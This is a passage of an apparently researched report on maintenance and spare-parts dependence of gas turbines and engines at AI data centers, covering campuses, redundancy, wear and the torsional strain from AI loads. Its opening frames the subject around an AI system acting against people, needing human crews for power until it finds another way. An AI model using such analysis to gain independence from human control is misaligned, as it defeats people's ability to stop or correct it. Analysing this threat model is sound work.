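# Maintenance and Spare-Parts Dependence of Gas Turbines and Engines at AI Data Centers

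## What generates the power at AI campuses, and who looks after it?

A growing number of AI data centers generate their own electricity, mostly by burning natural gas in on-site turbines or piston engines. These installations are called behind-the-meter plants because they are on the data center's side of the utility meter. Only some of them have a grid connection. The machines wear as they run, so they need inspection and servicing after set numbers of running hours, and eventually an overhaul with parts that few companies can make. This dependence is relevant to an argument in AI safety. An AI system acting against people would need electricity, and if its power plant would fail without technicians and spare parts, it would need people too, at least until it found another way to get the work done. How soon it would need them depends on the machines, the crews and the stock of parts.

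Companies build these plants because grid power takes too long to get. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the wait for most new grid generation at about five years from the connection request, and estimates that an AI cloud earns $10 billion to $12 billion in revenue a year per gigawatt. Buyers therefore tend to take whichever generator they can get soonest, so many fleets are mixed, and some include rented or second-hand machines.

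*What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis tracked about 75 gigawatts (GW) of firm orders for behind-the-meter AI power in September 2026, of which buyers had placed about 20 GW in the second quarter alone. The article forecast that on-site plants in the United States would supply about 3 GW of IT load (the power drawn by the computers, excluding cooling) by the end of 2026. Generator ratings and IT load are different measures, so the ratio of the two figures isn't meaningful, but the gap is wide enough to show that most of this fleet has yet to start up and therefore has no maintenance history.

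### How a turbine and an engine make electricity

In a gas turbine, rows of spinning blades compress incoming air and push it into a combustor, where fuel burns continuously. The hot gas expands through a second set of blades, the turbine itself, and turns a shaft. Part of the shaft's power drives the compressor and the rest drives a generator. The combustor and the first turbine stages, known as the hot section, are exposed to the hottest gas and wear fastest. A turbine that runs hotter gets more electricity out of its fuel and starts faster, but it costs more to install and maintain, and its blades need nickel alloys that only a handful of foundries can cast.

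A gas engine, or reciprocating engine, works like a car engine but is much larger. Each piston draws in air and gas and compresses the mixture, which burns and pushes the piston back before the piston forces out the exhaust. A crankshaft turns the pistons' up-and-down motion into rotation, which drives the generator. Temperatures stay around 600 to 700°C, as Pandey and colleagues note, so only some components of the pistons, combustion chambers and turbochargers need rare alloys. The rest can be made of cast iron, steel and aluminum.

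### The three machine families

An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine adapted for use on the ground. It is light enough for a crew to lift out and swap for another. GE Vernova's LM2500, at about 34 megawatts (MW), and LM6000, at about 57 MW, dominate the market. Both reach full output within five to ten minutes of a cold start, so utilities have used them as "peakers" that run only when the grid is short of power. A turbine that runs around the clock at a data center accumulates operating hours far faster than a peaker.

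Industrial gas turbines, which produce about 5 to 50 MW, are designed from the start for use on the ground. Data centers commonly use the Titan series from Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar subsidiary, and Siemens Energy's SGT-800. Industrial turbines are heavier than aeroderivatives and usually run cooler. Their simpler construction makes them cheaper to service, but they burn more fuel for the same output and take about 20 minutes to start.

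Reciprocating engines are smaller still. High-speed engines, such as INNIO's Jenbacher J624 and Caterpillar's G3520, turn at 1,500 to 1,800 revolutions per minute and deliver roughly 0.5 to 4.5 MW. Medium-speed engines, such as those of the Finnish manufacturer Wärtsilä, turn at 500 to 1,000 revolutions per minute and deliver about 5 to 20 MW, and their slower motion puts less stress on the parts. Engines tolerate dust, hot weather and impure fuel better than many turbines do, but they require a lot of labor because a large campus needs so many of them. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a 2 GW plant might have 500 engines and that, if each needed minor servicing every 2,000 hours, the crew would carry out about 40 services a week.

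Data center plans also include heavy-duty turbines of several hundred megawatts, the kind that utilities buy. These take 24 to 30 months to build, install and test, so the early campuses relied on smaller machines. Some sites use fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and need their cell stacks replaced after about five to six years. SpaceX is seeking a permit for 4 GW of fuel cells at its planned Starbase data center (Walton, 2026, *SpaceX Seeks Texas Air Permit for Fuel Cells*).

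A Siemens Energy executive told Bigica (2026), in *The Gigawatt Era*, that data centers account for about a quarter of the company's gas turbine orders. Data centers compete with utilities for every turbine, however, and by September 2026 the earliest open production slots were after 2030. New orders have moved toward engines. Holbrook and colleagues counted 22 manufacturers with data center orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier. More suppliers give buyers more choice, but they also mean more designs in service whose parts are not interchangeable.

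### Five campuses

At Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe built a 360 MW plant for the flagship campus of Stargate, the data center venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The plant has ten turbines, five LM2500s and five Solar Titan 350s. Thermal images in *This permit, common for dry cleaners* (Simon, 2026) show one of the ten running in late March 2026. The plant provides bridge power, which means it supplies power until the grid connection is ready and then becomes the backup.

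OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, also in Texas, depends much more heavily on its engines because it has no grid connection. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the power company VoltaGrid received a permit on November 19, 2026 for 620 gas engines there, with a combined capacity of 2,582 MW. An earlier permit had covered only 210 engines. The design uses an unusually large number of engines of one model, the Jenbacher J624. SemiAnalysis put the number at more than five hundred in September, when the site was about to start operating.

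The plant in Southaven, Mississippi, belongs to xAI, now part of SpaceX, and sends its power across the state line to the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis. A lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights group, alleged that the plant had at least 27 turbines and 495 MW by April 2026. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* reports that by July state regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines and capacity had reached about 1,775 MW. The company then agreed to remove all 69 by 2027, according to Nguyen's *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (2026). A permanent plant of 41 turbines and 1.2 GW is to follow. Ireland's *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (2026) reports that the state's permit board upheld the permanent plant's permit after a hearing on November 9 and 10. A federal judge refused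 on October 30 to dismiss the NAACP's case over the temporary turbines, so it continues, according to Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026). At least some of the site's turbines are aeroderivatives, including a group of eight described in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines*.

Meta's Socrates South plant in Ohio, which the pipeline company Williams is building, has a mixed fleet. As of December 2025 it consisted of three Solar Titan 250s, nine Solar Titan 130s, three Siemens SGT-400s and fifteen Caterpillar 3520 engines. These 30 machines are rated at 306 MW in total, for a load of 200 MW. Pandey and colleagues read the mixture as a sign that Williams put speed ahead of a uniform maintenance schedule, and it is hard to think of another reason.

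Google's site in Armstrong County, Texas, will have 930 MW of off-grid aeroderivative turbines, according to Holbrook and colleagues. They don't say how many turbines, but 930 MW would take about 27 the size of the LM2500 or 16 the size of the LM6000. *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center and Generation Complex in Texas Panhandle* (Patel, 2026) describes the Meitner Energy Center, a complex with more than 1 GW of wind, solar, storage and gas power that Google and the energy developer Intersect launched in June 2026. Armstrong County is also in the Panhandle, so the two may be the same project. If so, the turbines could run less when the wind blows, which would slow their wear.

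### Spare machines: the N+1+1 rule

Turbines and engines stop for faults and planned maintenance, so a plant that has to carry its load without the grid needs more machines than the load requires. The usual target, N+1+1, is enough units to carry the load (N), one more in case a unit fails, and another to cover for one that is out for maintenance.

Pandey and colleagues give the example of a data center that draws 200 MW from nine aeroderivative turbines of 30 MW each. Seven run at about 95% of full output to supply the 200 MW. The eighth starts if one of the seven fails, and the ninth is the maintenance reserve. In a hot climate the same site may need ten or eleven turbines, because hot air means they have to be derated (run below their rated output).

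When one of the seven running turbines trips, the other six can deliver at most 180 MW. During the minutes that the eighth needs to start, batteries have to supply the missing 20 MW or the data center has to shed some load. If nobody repairs the failed turbine, the plant can lose a second one and still carry the full load, but all seven remaining turbines have to run, with none in reserve. A third loss reduces capacity to 180 MW, or 90% of the load, and each loss after that removes another 30 MW. The plant can keep running through these failures at reduced capacity, provided that the control system can match the computers' demand to the power still available.

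Engines spread the same reserve over more machines. In a second example for the same 200 MW, 23 of 26 engines run at about 80% output and three stand idle. If one fails, the other running engines each take on a little more load, so the site doesn't have to wait for a cold start.

Only part of a plant's rated surplus is reserve. VoltaGrid originally planned 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of computers in Shackelford County, an excess of 64%, but most of the excess is for cooling on hot days. Pandey and colleagues attribute only 10 to 17% to redundancy. Campuses that mainly train models may have less reserve, since a training run can tolerate an interruption and the owner can save the cost of extra turbines.

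### Who runs the plants

Some AI companies own their generators. SpaceX owns those at Southaven, although xAI also rented turbines from the leasing firm Solaris to start its Memphis data centers sooner. In September 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $3.4 billion to take over a supplier's orders for 1.7 GW of Caterpillar generators, including installation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*. An owner still has to hire a crew or pay another firm to provide one. At other campuses, the data center's developer is responsible for the power plant and includes it in the lease.

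An energy-as-a-service firm buys, operates and maintains the machines itself and sells the electricity under a long contract. VoltaGrid is the best-known example, and its contracts commit it to a level of uptime as well as a quantity of power. In a smaller deal of the same kind, Kodiak Gas Services (2026) announced in September that it would supply a West Texas data center with 76 MW from about 40 engines for six years. The AI company in such an arrangement may employ nobody who can service an engine. The contractor has the knowledge and the tools, and probably owns the spare-parts storeroom too.

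Manufacturers have begun to take on the same role. Enchanted Rock builds 0.5 MW generator sets around a V12 gas engine and sells power from them. The company that designed and built a machine is called its original equipment manufacturer, or OEM.

Whoever runs the plant, its operators watch the controls, respond to alarms, change filters and oil, and do the lighter scheduled work. For heavier work, such as rebuilding a turbine, the plant's owner commonly signs a long-term service agreement, a multi-year contract under which the OEM or another firm supplies parts, inspections and overhauls. Some vendors also offer to swap a turbine's worn core for a replacement so the plant doesn't have to wait for a repair. One supplier's contract can depend on another's. VoltaGrid, for example, may owe a campus power around the clock while relying on INNIO for Jenbacher parts, and the AI company has no direct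 claim on INNIO.

### Losing parts and losing people

Sanctions or a factory shutdown would cut off new parts but leave the local crew in place. The crew could keep inspecting and adjusting the machines, use the spare parts in stock, run the turbines more gently, and take parts from one machine to repair another. Salvage should help more among the hundreds of identical engines in Shackelford County than at Socrates South, where parts from one SGT-400 fit only two others.

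An evacuation would leave nobody on site to fit spare parts, even if the storeroom were full. Small faults would then matter as much as worn blades, because a blocked filter or failed sensor that a technician could deal with in an hour can stop a healthy turbine and leave it out of service. A plant without people can therefore lose machines from the first week, whereas one that lacks only new parts runs down as its components wear out.

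## What wears a gas turbine out, and do AI workloads wear it faster?

A plant that can't get new parts can run only until the ones it has wear out, and in a gas turbine the hot section usually wears out first. In many modern turbines, the gas that reaches the first row of turbine blades is hotter than the melting point of the blades' alloy. The blades survive because air from the compressor cools them through internal passages and a coating shields them from the heat. Hot-section parts undergo several kinds of damage at once, and each kind can speed up the others.

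### How the parts wear

Creep is the slow stretching of metal under a steady load at high temperature. A spinning blade pulls on its root with a force thousands of times its own weight. Over thousands of hours, the blade grows longer and tiny cavities form inside it. The cavities join into cracks, and if nobody replaces the blade in time, a piece can break off and damage everything downstream. Cavities form mostly at the boundaries between the metal's crystals, so foundries cast the most heavily loaded blades as a single crystal, which is one reason so few companies can make them.

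In oxidation, oxygen in the hot gas reacts with the blade from the surface inward. The blade's coating contains aluminum, which forms a thin layer of aluminum oxide that slows the reaction. Bits of this layer flake off as the blade heats and cools, and the coating uses up more aluminum to replace them. When the aluminum runs out, oxygen reaches the alloy underneath.

Hot corrosion is a faster reaction that needs contaminants. Sodium from sea air or dirty fuel combines with sulfur to form molten salts, which dissolve the oxide layer. Clean pipeline gas and good air filters prevent most of it.

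Many hot parts also have a ceramic coating that insulates the metal. Where a patch of ceramic breaks off, the metal beneath it runs hotter, which speeds up creep and oxidation. A workshop can strip and recoat a blade before the damage goes deep into the alloy, but after that the blade has to be scrapped.

Thermal fatigue comes from changes in temperature. During a start, the thin edges of a blade heat up faster than its thick middle, which keeps them from expanding freely. During a stop, the edges cool first and the strain reverses. Each cycle adds a little damage, and eventually a crack opens, often at an edge or a cooling hole. A trip (an emergency shutdown) damages the metal more than a normal stop, because the flame goes out at once and much cooler air blows over the hot parts.

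The compressor doesn't get hot enough for most of this, and its main problem is fouling, the build-up of dust and oil on its blades, which reduces airflow and therefore the turbine's output. In *Updating calculations of maintenance intervals, factored hours*, the consultant Luke Williams describes a GE turbine in an industrial area that lost 3% of its output in one winter month, while its compressor's efficiency fell from 88% to 85%. Operators can track fouling through the turbine's performance and reverse much of it by washing the compressor, as TWI's *What are the factors influencing maintenance intervals for gas turbines* explains. Removing it is cheap but has to be done repeatedly. Operators usually wash a running turbine with water only when the air is above 50°F, because ice can form in the inlet and break compressor blades. In cold weather, Williams recommends an old GE factory method,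 slowly pouring about nine pounds of rice into the inlet, which recovered about 2% on the turbine he describes.

The bearings of heavy-duty and most industrial turbines support the shaft on a film of pressurized oil. While the film lasts, the metal surfaces don't touch and hardly wear. Most damage comes from dirty oil, a failed oil pump or slow rotation during starts and stops. Aeroderivatives keep the original jet engine's ball and roller bearings, whose surfaces eventually start to flake.

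### How GE counts wear

A turbine's running hours are a poor measure of its wear, since an hour at full heat does more damage than an hour at a lower temperature. GE Vernova publishes a correction for its heavy-duty turbines in *Heavy-Duty Gas Turbine Operating and Maintenance Considerations*, a manual that engineers call GER-3620. For each way of running the turbine, the operator works out

factored hours = K × Af × Ap × t

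where t is the actual running time. K allows for water or steam injected into the combustor and is normally 1.0 without injection. Af allows for the fuel and is 1.0 for natural gas. Ap allows for the load. The operator adds up the factored hours and then calculates

maintenance factor = factored hours ÷ actual hours

maintenance interval = baseline interval ÷ maintenance factor

The baseline maintenance interval is for a turbine that burns natural gas at base load, the highest output that GE allows for a normal parts life. Heavier fuels use up this interval faster. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Hot Section Maintenance Interval Estimation for General Electric Combustion Turbines* (2005) counts an hour on distillate, a fuel similar to diesel, as 1.5 hours for hot-section parts, an hour on crude oil as 2.5, and an hour on residual oil as 3.5.

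Firing temperature, the temperature of the gas as it enters the turbine's first stage, has a much larger effect. An operator can temporarily get extra power by burning more fuel and letting this temperature rise 100°F above its base-load value. GE calls this peak load. Williams's *Are your GE B/E-Class hot parts and rotor* reports GE's figures for older turbines, which count an hour at peak load as six hours for the hot-section parts and two for the rotor, the heavy assembly of shaft and disks that holds the blades.

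If a turbine runs for 8,000 hours in a year on natural gas, 500 of them at peak load, its hot-section parts accumulate 7,500 + (6 × 500) = 10,500 factored hours. The peak hours are 6% of the running time but account for 29% of the factored hours. The maintenance factor is 10,500 ÷ 8,000, or about 1.31, so a hot-section inspection with a baseline interval of 24,000 hours is due after about 18,300 actual hours. At 8,000 hours a year, that is 2.3 years instead of three.

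The effect on the rotor is much smaller. The rotor accumulates 7,500 + (2 × 500) = 8,500 factored hours, so its maintenance factor is about 1.06 and its 200,000-hour limit falls only to about 188,000 hours.

If a plant has lost some of its turbines, the operators could make up part of the lost output by firing the remaining ones harder. At the rate in this example, each hour of that would use up six hours of the life of parts they can't replace.

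### Do starts and hours add up?

GE counts a turbine's hours as a rough measure of creep and coating loss, and separately counts its starts as a rough measure of thermal fatigue. For the large turbines that EPRI examined, the hot section was due for an overhaul after 24,000 factored hours or 900 factored starts, whichever came first. A fast start counts as two normal ones, and GE rated a trip at 40% load as 4.2 times as damaging as a normal start and stop.

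EPRI objects to keeping the two counts apart. Under GE's rule a turbine with 23,999 hours and 899 starts can stay in service, while one with 24,001 hours and a single start needs an overhaul. Laboratory tests show that creep shortens a metal's fatigue life and that fatigue shortens its creep life. The simplest way to combine them is to add the shares:

share of creep life used + share of fatigue life used = 1 at failure

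Under this rule, a turbine with 12,000 hours and 450 starts has used up its life if GE's limits are the true lives, although GE counts it as only halfway through. Some metals fail even sooner than the rule predicts. A test curve for Alloy 800H, a heat-resistant metal, shows that once the metal has used 10% of its creep life, it fails after little more than 10% of its fatigue life. EPRI also cites GE's own survey of a smaller turbine, the PGT10, in which failures of one combustor part roughly followed the straight line that the adding rule predicts.

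EPRI couldn't tell whether GE's limits were too loose or too strict overall. GE may have set the hours and starts limits low enough to be safe for a turbine that reaches both at once. In that case, a turbine with many hours and few starts could run far past 24,000 hours. For example, if the adding rule only just allows a turbine to reach both limits together, the hours limit for one that hardly ever stops could be as high as 48,000.

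Data centers run their turbines for long stretches with few starts, so they would benefit from this more generous case. But EPRI also found that GE's limits can be too lenient. Its stress model predicted that the first-stage blades of GE's 7FA+ would crack at a cooling hole before the turbine reached GE's limit on starts. Field inspections then found such cracks, and GE cut the inspection interval for those parts to 350 starts.

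### What derating does to wear

Derating lengthens a turbine's life mainly by cooling its hot section. A thread on the engineering forum Control.com, *Calculating HGPI interval for GE frame 6b*, reproduces GE's load factor for older turbines above base load:

Ap = e^(0.018 × ΔT)

Here ΔT is the rise in firing temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. A rise of 100°F gives e^1.8, or about 6, which is where the six-for-one rule comes from. On this curve, wear doubles with every 39°F. Creep should slow just as steeply when the turbine runs cooler. But GE sets Ap at 1.0 for all loads up to base load, so an operator who derates a turbine gets no extra hours in the official count.

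GE has reason to be cautious because a lower load doesn't always mean a lower firing temperature. Operators reduce output by cutting the fuel, and the control system often closes adjustable vanes at the compressor inlet at the same time. Less air then mixes with less fuel, so the flame stays about as hot. This keeps a low-emission combustor stable or the exhaust hot enough to make steam. A turbine at 80% load may therefore put less force on its shaft while its blades stay nearly as hot. To make the blades last longer, an operator has to lower the firing temperature itself, which may raise emissions or make the flame less stable.

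Williams has tried to work out how much derating helps, using the example of a GE 6B turbine at a plant in the Midwest. It ran at 84% of its rating on average because the plant's steam customer couldn't take more steam. Its exhaust was about 30°F cooler than the base-load setting, which corresponds to a firing temperature about 50°F lower. By 2013 the turbine had run for more than 50,000 hours without a major inspection, and when inspectors opened it they found few problems in the compressor or the hot section. One turbine doesn't prove a general rule, but the result is consistent with lower firing temperatures reducing wear.

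Williams's formula for the gain is less well supported. GE cuts the rotor's 200,000-hour limit by 100,000 hours for a turbine that always runs 100°F above its base-load temperature. Williams assumes that running 100°F below that temperature adds the same number of hours, which gives a limit of 300,000 hours and a maintenance factor of 0.667. He then draws a straight line between that point and base load. GE has not endorsed this rule, and wear that doubles every 39°F doesn't follow a straight line.

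The column also contains arithmetic errors. It prints the formula backwards, so that a turbine running 100°F cool gets no benefit and one at base load gets the full benefit. The correct version of the straight line is

maintenance factor = 1 − 0.333 × (degrees F below base ÷ 100)

Two of the three factors Williams calculates are also wrong. The table below gives his figures, the corrected ones, and the result of extending GE's curve for hot-section parts below base load, which GE doesn't do.

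| Firing temperature below base | Williams's factor | Straight line, corrected | GE's curve, continued downward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12°F | 0.933 | 0.960 | 0.81 |
| 36°F | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.52 |
| 48°F | 0.807 | 0.840 | 0.42 |

Williams concluded in 2024, using data from timers in the turbine's control system, that the rotor's interval could increase from 200,000 to 220,372 hours. He calls this a 9% increase, but it is 10%. Correcting his factors reduces the increase to between 7.5% and 9%, depending on how the hours were divided between the two cooler temperature bands. His figure for the combustor is further off. He extends its inspection interval from 12,000 to 14,441 hours, a 20% gain that even his uncorrected factors can't produce.

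Williams's later column reports nineteen months of readings, which confirm that the turbine kept running cool. The readings don't measure wear on its parts, so they can't show which curve is right. The straight line is probably too pessimistic for creep in the hot section. At 50°F below base, it gives a factor of 0.83. GE's curve would give 0.41, so the parts would last more than twice as long as at base load. But oxidation and thermal fatigue may not follow the same curve, so the real gain for a whole turbine may be smaller.

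GER-3620 doesn't cover the LM2500s and LM6000s at AI campuses, so none of this sets their maintenance schedule. Operators mostly maintain these aeroderivatives on condition, which means they inspect them regularly and keep them in service until an inspection shows that they need work. The most useful check is a borescope inspection, a look inside the stopped turbine with a camera probe. Heat damages aeroderivative blades in the same ways as blades in the turbines GER-3620 covers, so inspectors find cracks sooner if the machines run hard and later if they run cooler.

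### How computing loads twist a shaft

GE's formula contains no term for rapid changes in load, because they are rare at most power plants. AI training causes them constantly. Thousands of chips calculate in step, pause to exchange results and start again, so their power demand rises and falls together. In *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, a Bloomberg investigation (Malik, 2026), the head of a power equipment company said that half the load of a gigawatt data center can switch on and off every few seconds. Another executive said that a 1 GW site may draw 1.5 GW for a split second.

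These swings reach the turbine through its generator. When the computers draw more power, the magnetic force that resists the generator's rotation increases almost at once. The turbine at the other end of the shaft responds more slowly because the controls first have to add fuel. For a moment the generator slows slightly while the turbine keeps pushing, and the shaft between them twists. When demand drops, the shaft springs back.

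The heavy parts of the machine and the shaft sections between them act like weights joined by springs, with natural frequencies at which they twist back and forth most easily. If the load pulses at one of these frequencies, each pulse adds to the twisting, which can take 4 to 30 seconds to die down because there is little friction to stop it. A workload that repeats every few seconds is too slow to match such a frequency directly, but if its power rises and falls abruptly, the load also contains higher frequencies, and one of those may match.

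Twisting of this kind destroyed shafts at the Mohave power plant in 1970 and 1971. An electrical resonance with the transmission line caused it. The damage is called torsional fatigue, and like thermal fatigue, it builds up with each cycle.

Hossain, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Limiting the Impact of AI Data Centers on Fatigue Life*, calculated how large a swing a generator can take without losing any of its fatigue life. The team, mostly at Penn State University, began with the stress that steel can withstand indefinitely. Below a certain level, called the endurance limit, repeated stress does practically no damage, though the limit is lower for a shaft that already carries a steady load. They then modeled the turbine and generator as a row of masses joined by springs and found the stress that each megawatt of variation causes in every shaft section at every frequency. For each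 section and frequency,

allowed power swing = allowed stress swing ÷ stress per megawatt

The smallest result is the machine's limit. The method also keeps variations in the generator's frequency within 1.5 Hz, because turbine blades can vibrate dangerously when the shaft runs at the wrong speed.

For two large generators of about 900 MVA (roughly 900 MW) each, the limits were 1.17% and 1.02% of the rating. Engineers have long considered a single sudden change of up to 50% safe for a generator's shaft. A small swing at the wrong frequency can do more harm than a single large change because it repeats thousands of times.

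On a grid, each generator absorbs only part of a data center's power swing. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, the more vulnerable generator had a limit of 9.18 MW and took 28.34% of the variation, so the data center could swing by 9.18 ÷ 0.2834, or about 32 MW. When they simulated a swing of that size at one of the generator's natural frequencies, the stress stayed within the limit. Their more detailed model gave a limit of 71 MW for the data center, so the simple calculation left a wide margin in this case.

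The margin disappeared when the team simulated twelve data centers on a larger grid and let each swing by the amount that would have been safe on its own, between 35 and 84 MW. The variation reaching one generator totaled about 56 MW, three times its limit of 19 MW. The team estimated the damage to the shaft by counting the stress cycles of each size, dividing each count by the number of cycles the steel can survive at that stress, and adding the results. The metal should fail when the total reaches one, and by this calculation one section of the shaft would break. When the team cut the allowed swings to between 6 and 13 MW per site, all eight generators it checked stayed within their limits.

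Tesla funded the study and employs two of its authors. The mechanics are standard, but Tesla sells large batteries and so has a commercial interest in strict limits. The study also models large grid generators, and the smaller machines at AI campuses have different shafts and natural frequencies. In an LM2500, for example, hot gas from the engine's core drives a separate power turbine, which turns the generator. No shaft connects the power turbine to the core, so most of the twisting doesn't reach the core, which has the most expensive blades.

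A plant without a grid connection, however, has no other generators to share the swings. In the earlier example of seven 30 MW turbines supplying 200 MW, a 1% limit would allow each turbine a swing of 0.3 MW, or about 2 MW for the whole plant. Hossain and colleagues assume that a training load can vary by up to 25% of the data center's rating, which would be 50 MW here. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the 1% limit applies only near a natural frequency and may be wrong for small turbines. Still, the gap is large enough that the plant would need something between the turbines and the load to smooth the swings.

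### Reports of cracked turbines and broken cranks

Malik reports that damage consistent with this has already occurred. He interviewed more than three dozen people in the power industry for the Bloomberg investigation, and several said that cranks had broken off small gas engines at data centers. A piston engine's crankshaft twists with every firing stroke even under a steady load, so extra load swings could plausibly break it. One person said that gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis had developed cracks, and that the site had batteries to reduce the strain on its turbines. SpaceX didn't respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

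These accounts come from unnamed people, and the claim about Colossus comes from only one of them. Andrew Cunningham, the chief executive of GeoPura, is the only named source who described cracked turbines, and the cases he told Malik about were at much smaller data centers in the United Kingdom. He has a commercial interest in the issue because his company supplies hydrogen for fuel cells that smooth out power swings.

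The article doesn't report which turbine parts cracked, how long the machines had run, or how many were undamaged. The part matters because a crack in a blade or combustor could come from ordinary thermal fatigue, while a crack in a shaft or coupling would be much stronger evidence that the load caused it. The reports make it likely that AI loads have harmed some generators, but operators can't use the reports to estimate how much sooner a turbine will need an overhaul.

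A person who works on data center financing told Malik that some sites were running only about 80% of the time, although their owners had planned for continuous operation. This figure covers failures of every kind, so it is not a failure rate for turbines.

### Protecting the machines, and what it costs

The usual remedy is to put energy storage that responds faster than a turbine between the computers and the generators. A battery discharges when the computers suddenly draw more power and charges when they draw less, so the generator has a steadier load. Capacitors can handle the quickest spikes, and flywheels store energy in a spinning mass.

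*A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) recommends installing batteries alongside the gas turbines or engines from the start, before the site has a grid connection. Its simulations show that gas generation can reliably supply a data center during this period if paired with grid-forming batteries, which set the voltage and frequency instead of following another source. The simulations model the plant's electrical behavior but not wear in the batteries or turbines.

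The Uptime Institute, which advises data centers on reliability, and other people working with operators told Malik that batteries installed to smooth AI loads have sometimes needed replacement within months or even weeks. These batteries can charge and discharge every few seconds, so they go through far more cycles than batteries kept for power cuts. The same swing would strain a larger battery less, but larger batteries cost more, and several of Malik's sources said developers in a hurry were installing too little of this equipment.

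Engineering a power system for high reliability also takes time. The developer of a planned 2.67 GW campus in West Texas told Malik that power delivery would begin in 2028 instead of 2027 because the engineers needed longer to reach the 99.999% reliability that Microsoft requires.

Software can reduce the swings in demand. Some operators have their chips perform meaningless calculations during pauses in training so that demand never drops far. This needs no new equipment, but it wastes electricity. If a campus spends half its time at 500 MW and half at 1 GW, filling in the low periods completely raises its average demand from 750 MW to 1 GW. The generators then burn about a third more fuel and spend more hours at high load. This reduces fatigue in the shaft but increases creep in the blades.

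Operators can also reduce the strain on their generators by changing which computing jobs they run. The worst power swings come from large training runs in which all the chips change their power draw at the same time, and a site running many smaller, unrelated jobs has a steadier load. A campus that ran out of replacement batteries could therefore protect its generators by stopping its largest training runs and continuing the rest of its computing.

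## What maintenance does a gas turbine need, and when?

Even a turbine with a steady load needs regular work. An LM2500 or LM6000 usually needs a borescope inspection about every 4,000 running hours, a new hot section at about 25,000 hours and a major overhaul at about 50,000. In a major overhaul, a workshop takes the whole engine apart and rebuilds it. A turbine that ran constantly would need an inspection about every five and a half months, a hot section after about 2.9 years and an overhaul after about 5.7 years. The oil, the filters and the many small devices around the engine need attention much sooner.

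### Oil, filters and washing

Crews do much of the routine maintenance while the turbine is running. Riverview Energy Systems' *Malfunction Abatement Plan* (2022) gives the schedule for a small plant in Michigan, where two Solar turbines burn landfill gas. Each day an operator walks around the machines, records the gauge readings, checks the oil level and fuel pressure, and looks for leaks, frayed hoses and loose linkages. Once a month the crew takes oil samples and checks the batteries and wiring. This work requires no special tools, but the operator has to know the machine well enough to notice an unusual noise or vibration.

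Clean oil matters even more on an aeroderivative. A hard particle in the oil can damage the ball and roller bearings, and if a bearing fails, the engine usually has to come out, however few hours it has run. The trade magazine Combined Cycle Journal (2026) reported on the 2025 meeting of Western Turbine Users, an association of aeroderivative owners, where GE Vernova attributed most bearing trouble in the LM2500 to such particles. The company knew of no reliable warning sign. Vibration sensors had given false alarms, so attendees had more confidence in detectors that catch metal chips in the oil.

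Air filters slowly clog with dust, and the turbine loses output because it has to work harder to draw in air. The Riverview crew changes the filters' outer wraps twice a year and the filters themselves as needed. A dusty site in West Texas would probably need new filters more often. Changing them takes little skill, but someone has to be on site with a stock of filters.

Filters don't catch all the dust, so the crew also has to wash the compressor. For a thorough wash, the crew stops the turbine, lets it cool, and sprays in water and detergent while the starter turns the shaft. Riverview does this twice a year. Crews can also spray a running turbine, but some owners at the 2025 meeting saw little benefit from it, and others found that better filters reduced the need. GE Vernova advised each site to set its own washing interval based on borescope inspections and experience.

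### The inspection every 4,000 hours

For a borescope inspection, the crew stops the turbine, lets it cool and unscrews plugs in the casing. An inspector feeds a camera probe through each hole while a motorized tool slowly turns the rotor, so every blade passes in front of the camera. The inspector looks for cracks, burned edges, missing coating and rubbed blade tips. If any damage is within the manufacturer's limits, the crew puts the plugs back and restarts the turbine with the same parts.

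*Independent periodic health inspection* (2025), a brochure from the Dutch maintenance firm VBR Turbine Partners, describes a broader inspection of the LM6000. The engineers also examine the outside of the engine, the air inlet and the exhaust. They remove two fuel nozzles to measure wear, test the temperature sensors, analyze the oil, and check the mechanism that adjusts the angle of the compressor vanes. The firm allows about 60 working hours, or three ten-hour days for two engineers.

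In *Availability Evaluation of a Nuclear-Enabled Microgrid for a Data Center*, Shorthill, Lantgios and Cheng (2026) of Idaho National Laboratory calculate how many aeroderivative turbines a data center would need as backup for a nuclear reactor. They allow 72 hours of downtime for each hot-section exchange and 48 hours for each exchange of the engine's core, but only 12 hours for each borescope inspection. Planned maintenance then takes about 60 hours per turbine a year, or 0.7% of the time. If each inspection took three days instead, the total would be about 190 hours, or 2.2%. A plant with a turbine in reserve could cover either amount of downtime.

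The quality of an inspection depends on the inspector and the probe. One LM2500 owner at the 2025 meeting had been told an engine was "OK to run" after an inspection with an unsuitable borescope. A later inspection found several holes in the combustor liner. Owners of the LMS100, a larger GE aeroderivative, said more and more of their borescope plugs were sticking. If a crew can't remove a plug, the inspector can't see that part of the engine.

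Some damage found this way can be repaired without replacing the whole hot section. PROENERGY (2026), an American repair firm, says its workshop repaired one engine's high- and low-pressure turbines in three weeks, 57 days faster than a hot-section overhaul. The customer also saved $1.2 million by not leasing another engine in the meantime.

### A new hot section at 25,000 hours

The hot section is due for replacement after about three years of constant running. Working on site, the crew disconnects the rear of the engine, removes the combustor, the high-pressure turbine's blades and the stationary vanes that direct gas onto them, and installs a new or refurbished set. The compressor usually stays in place, and the crew replaces only the parts of it that have failed inspection.

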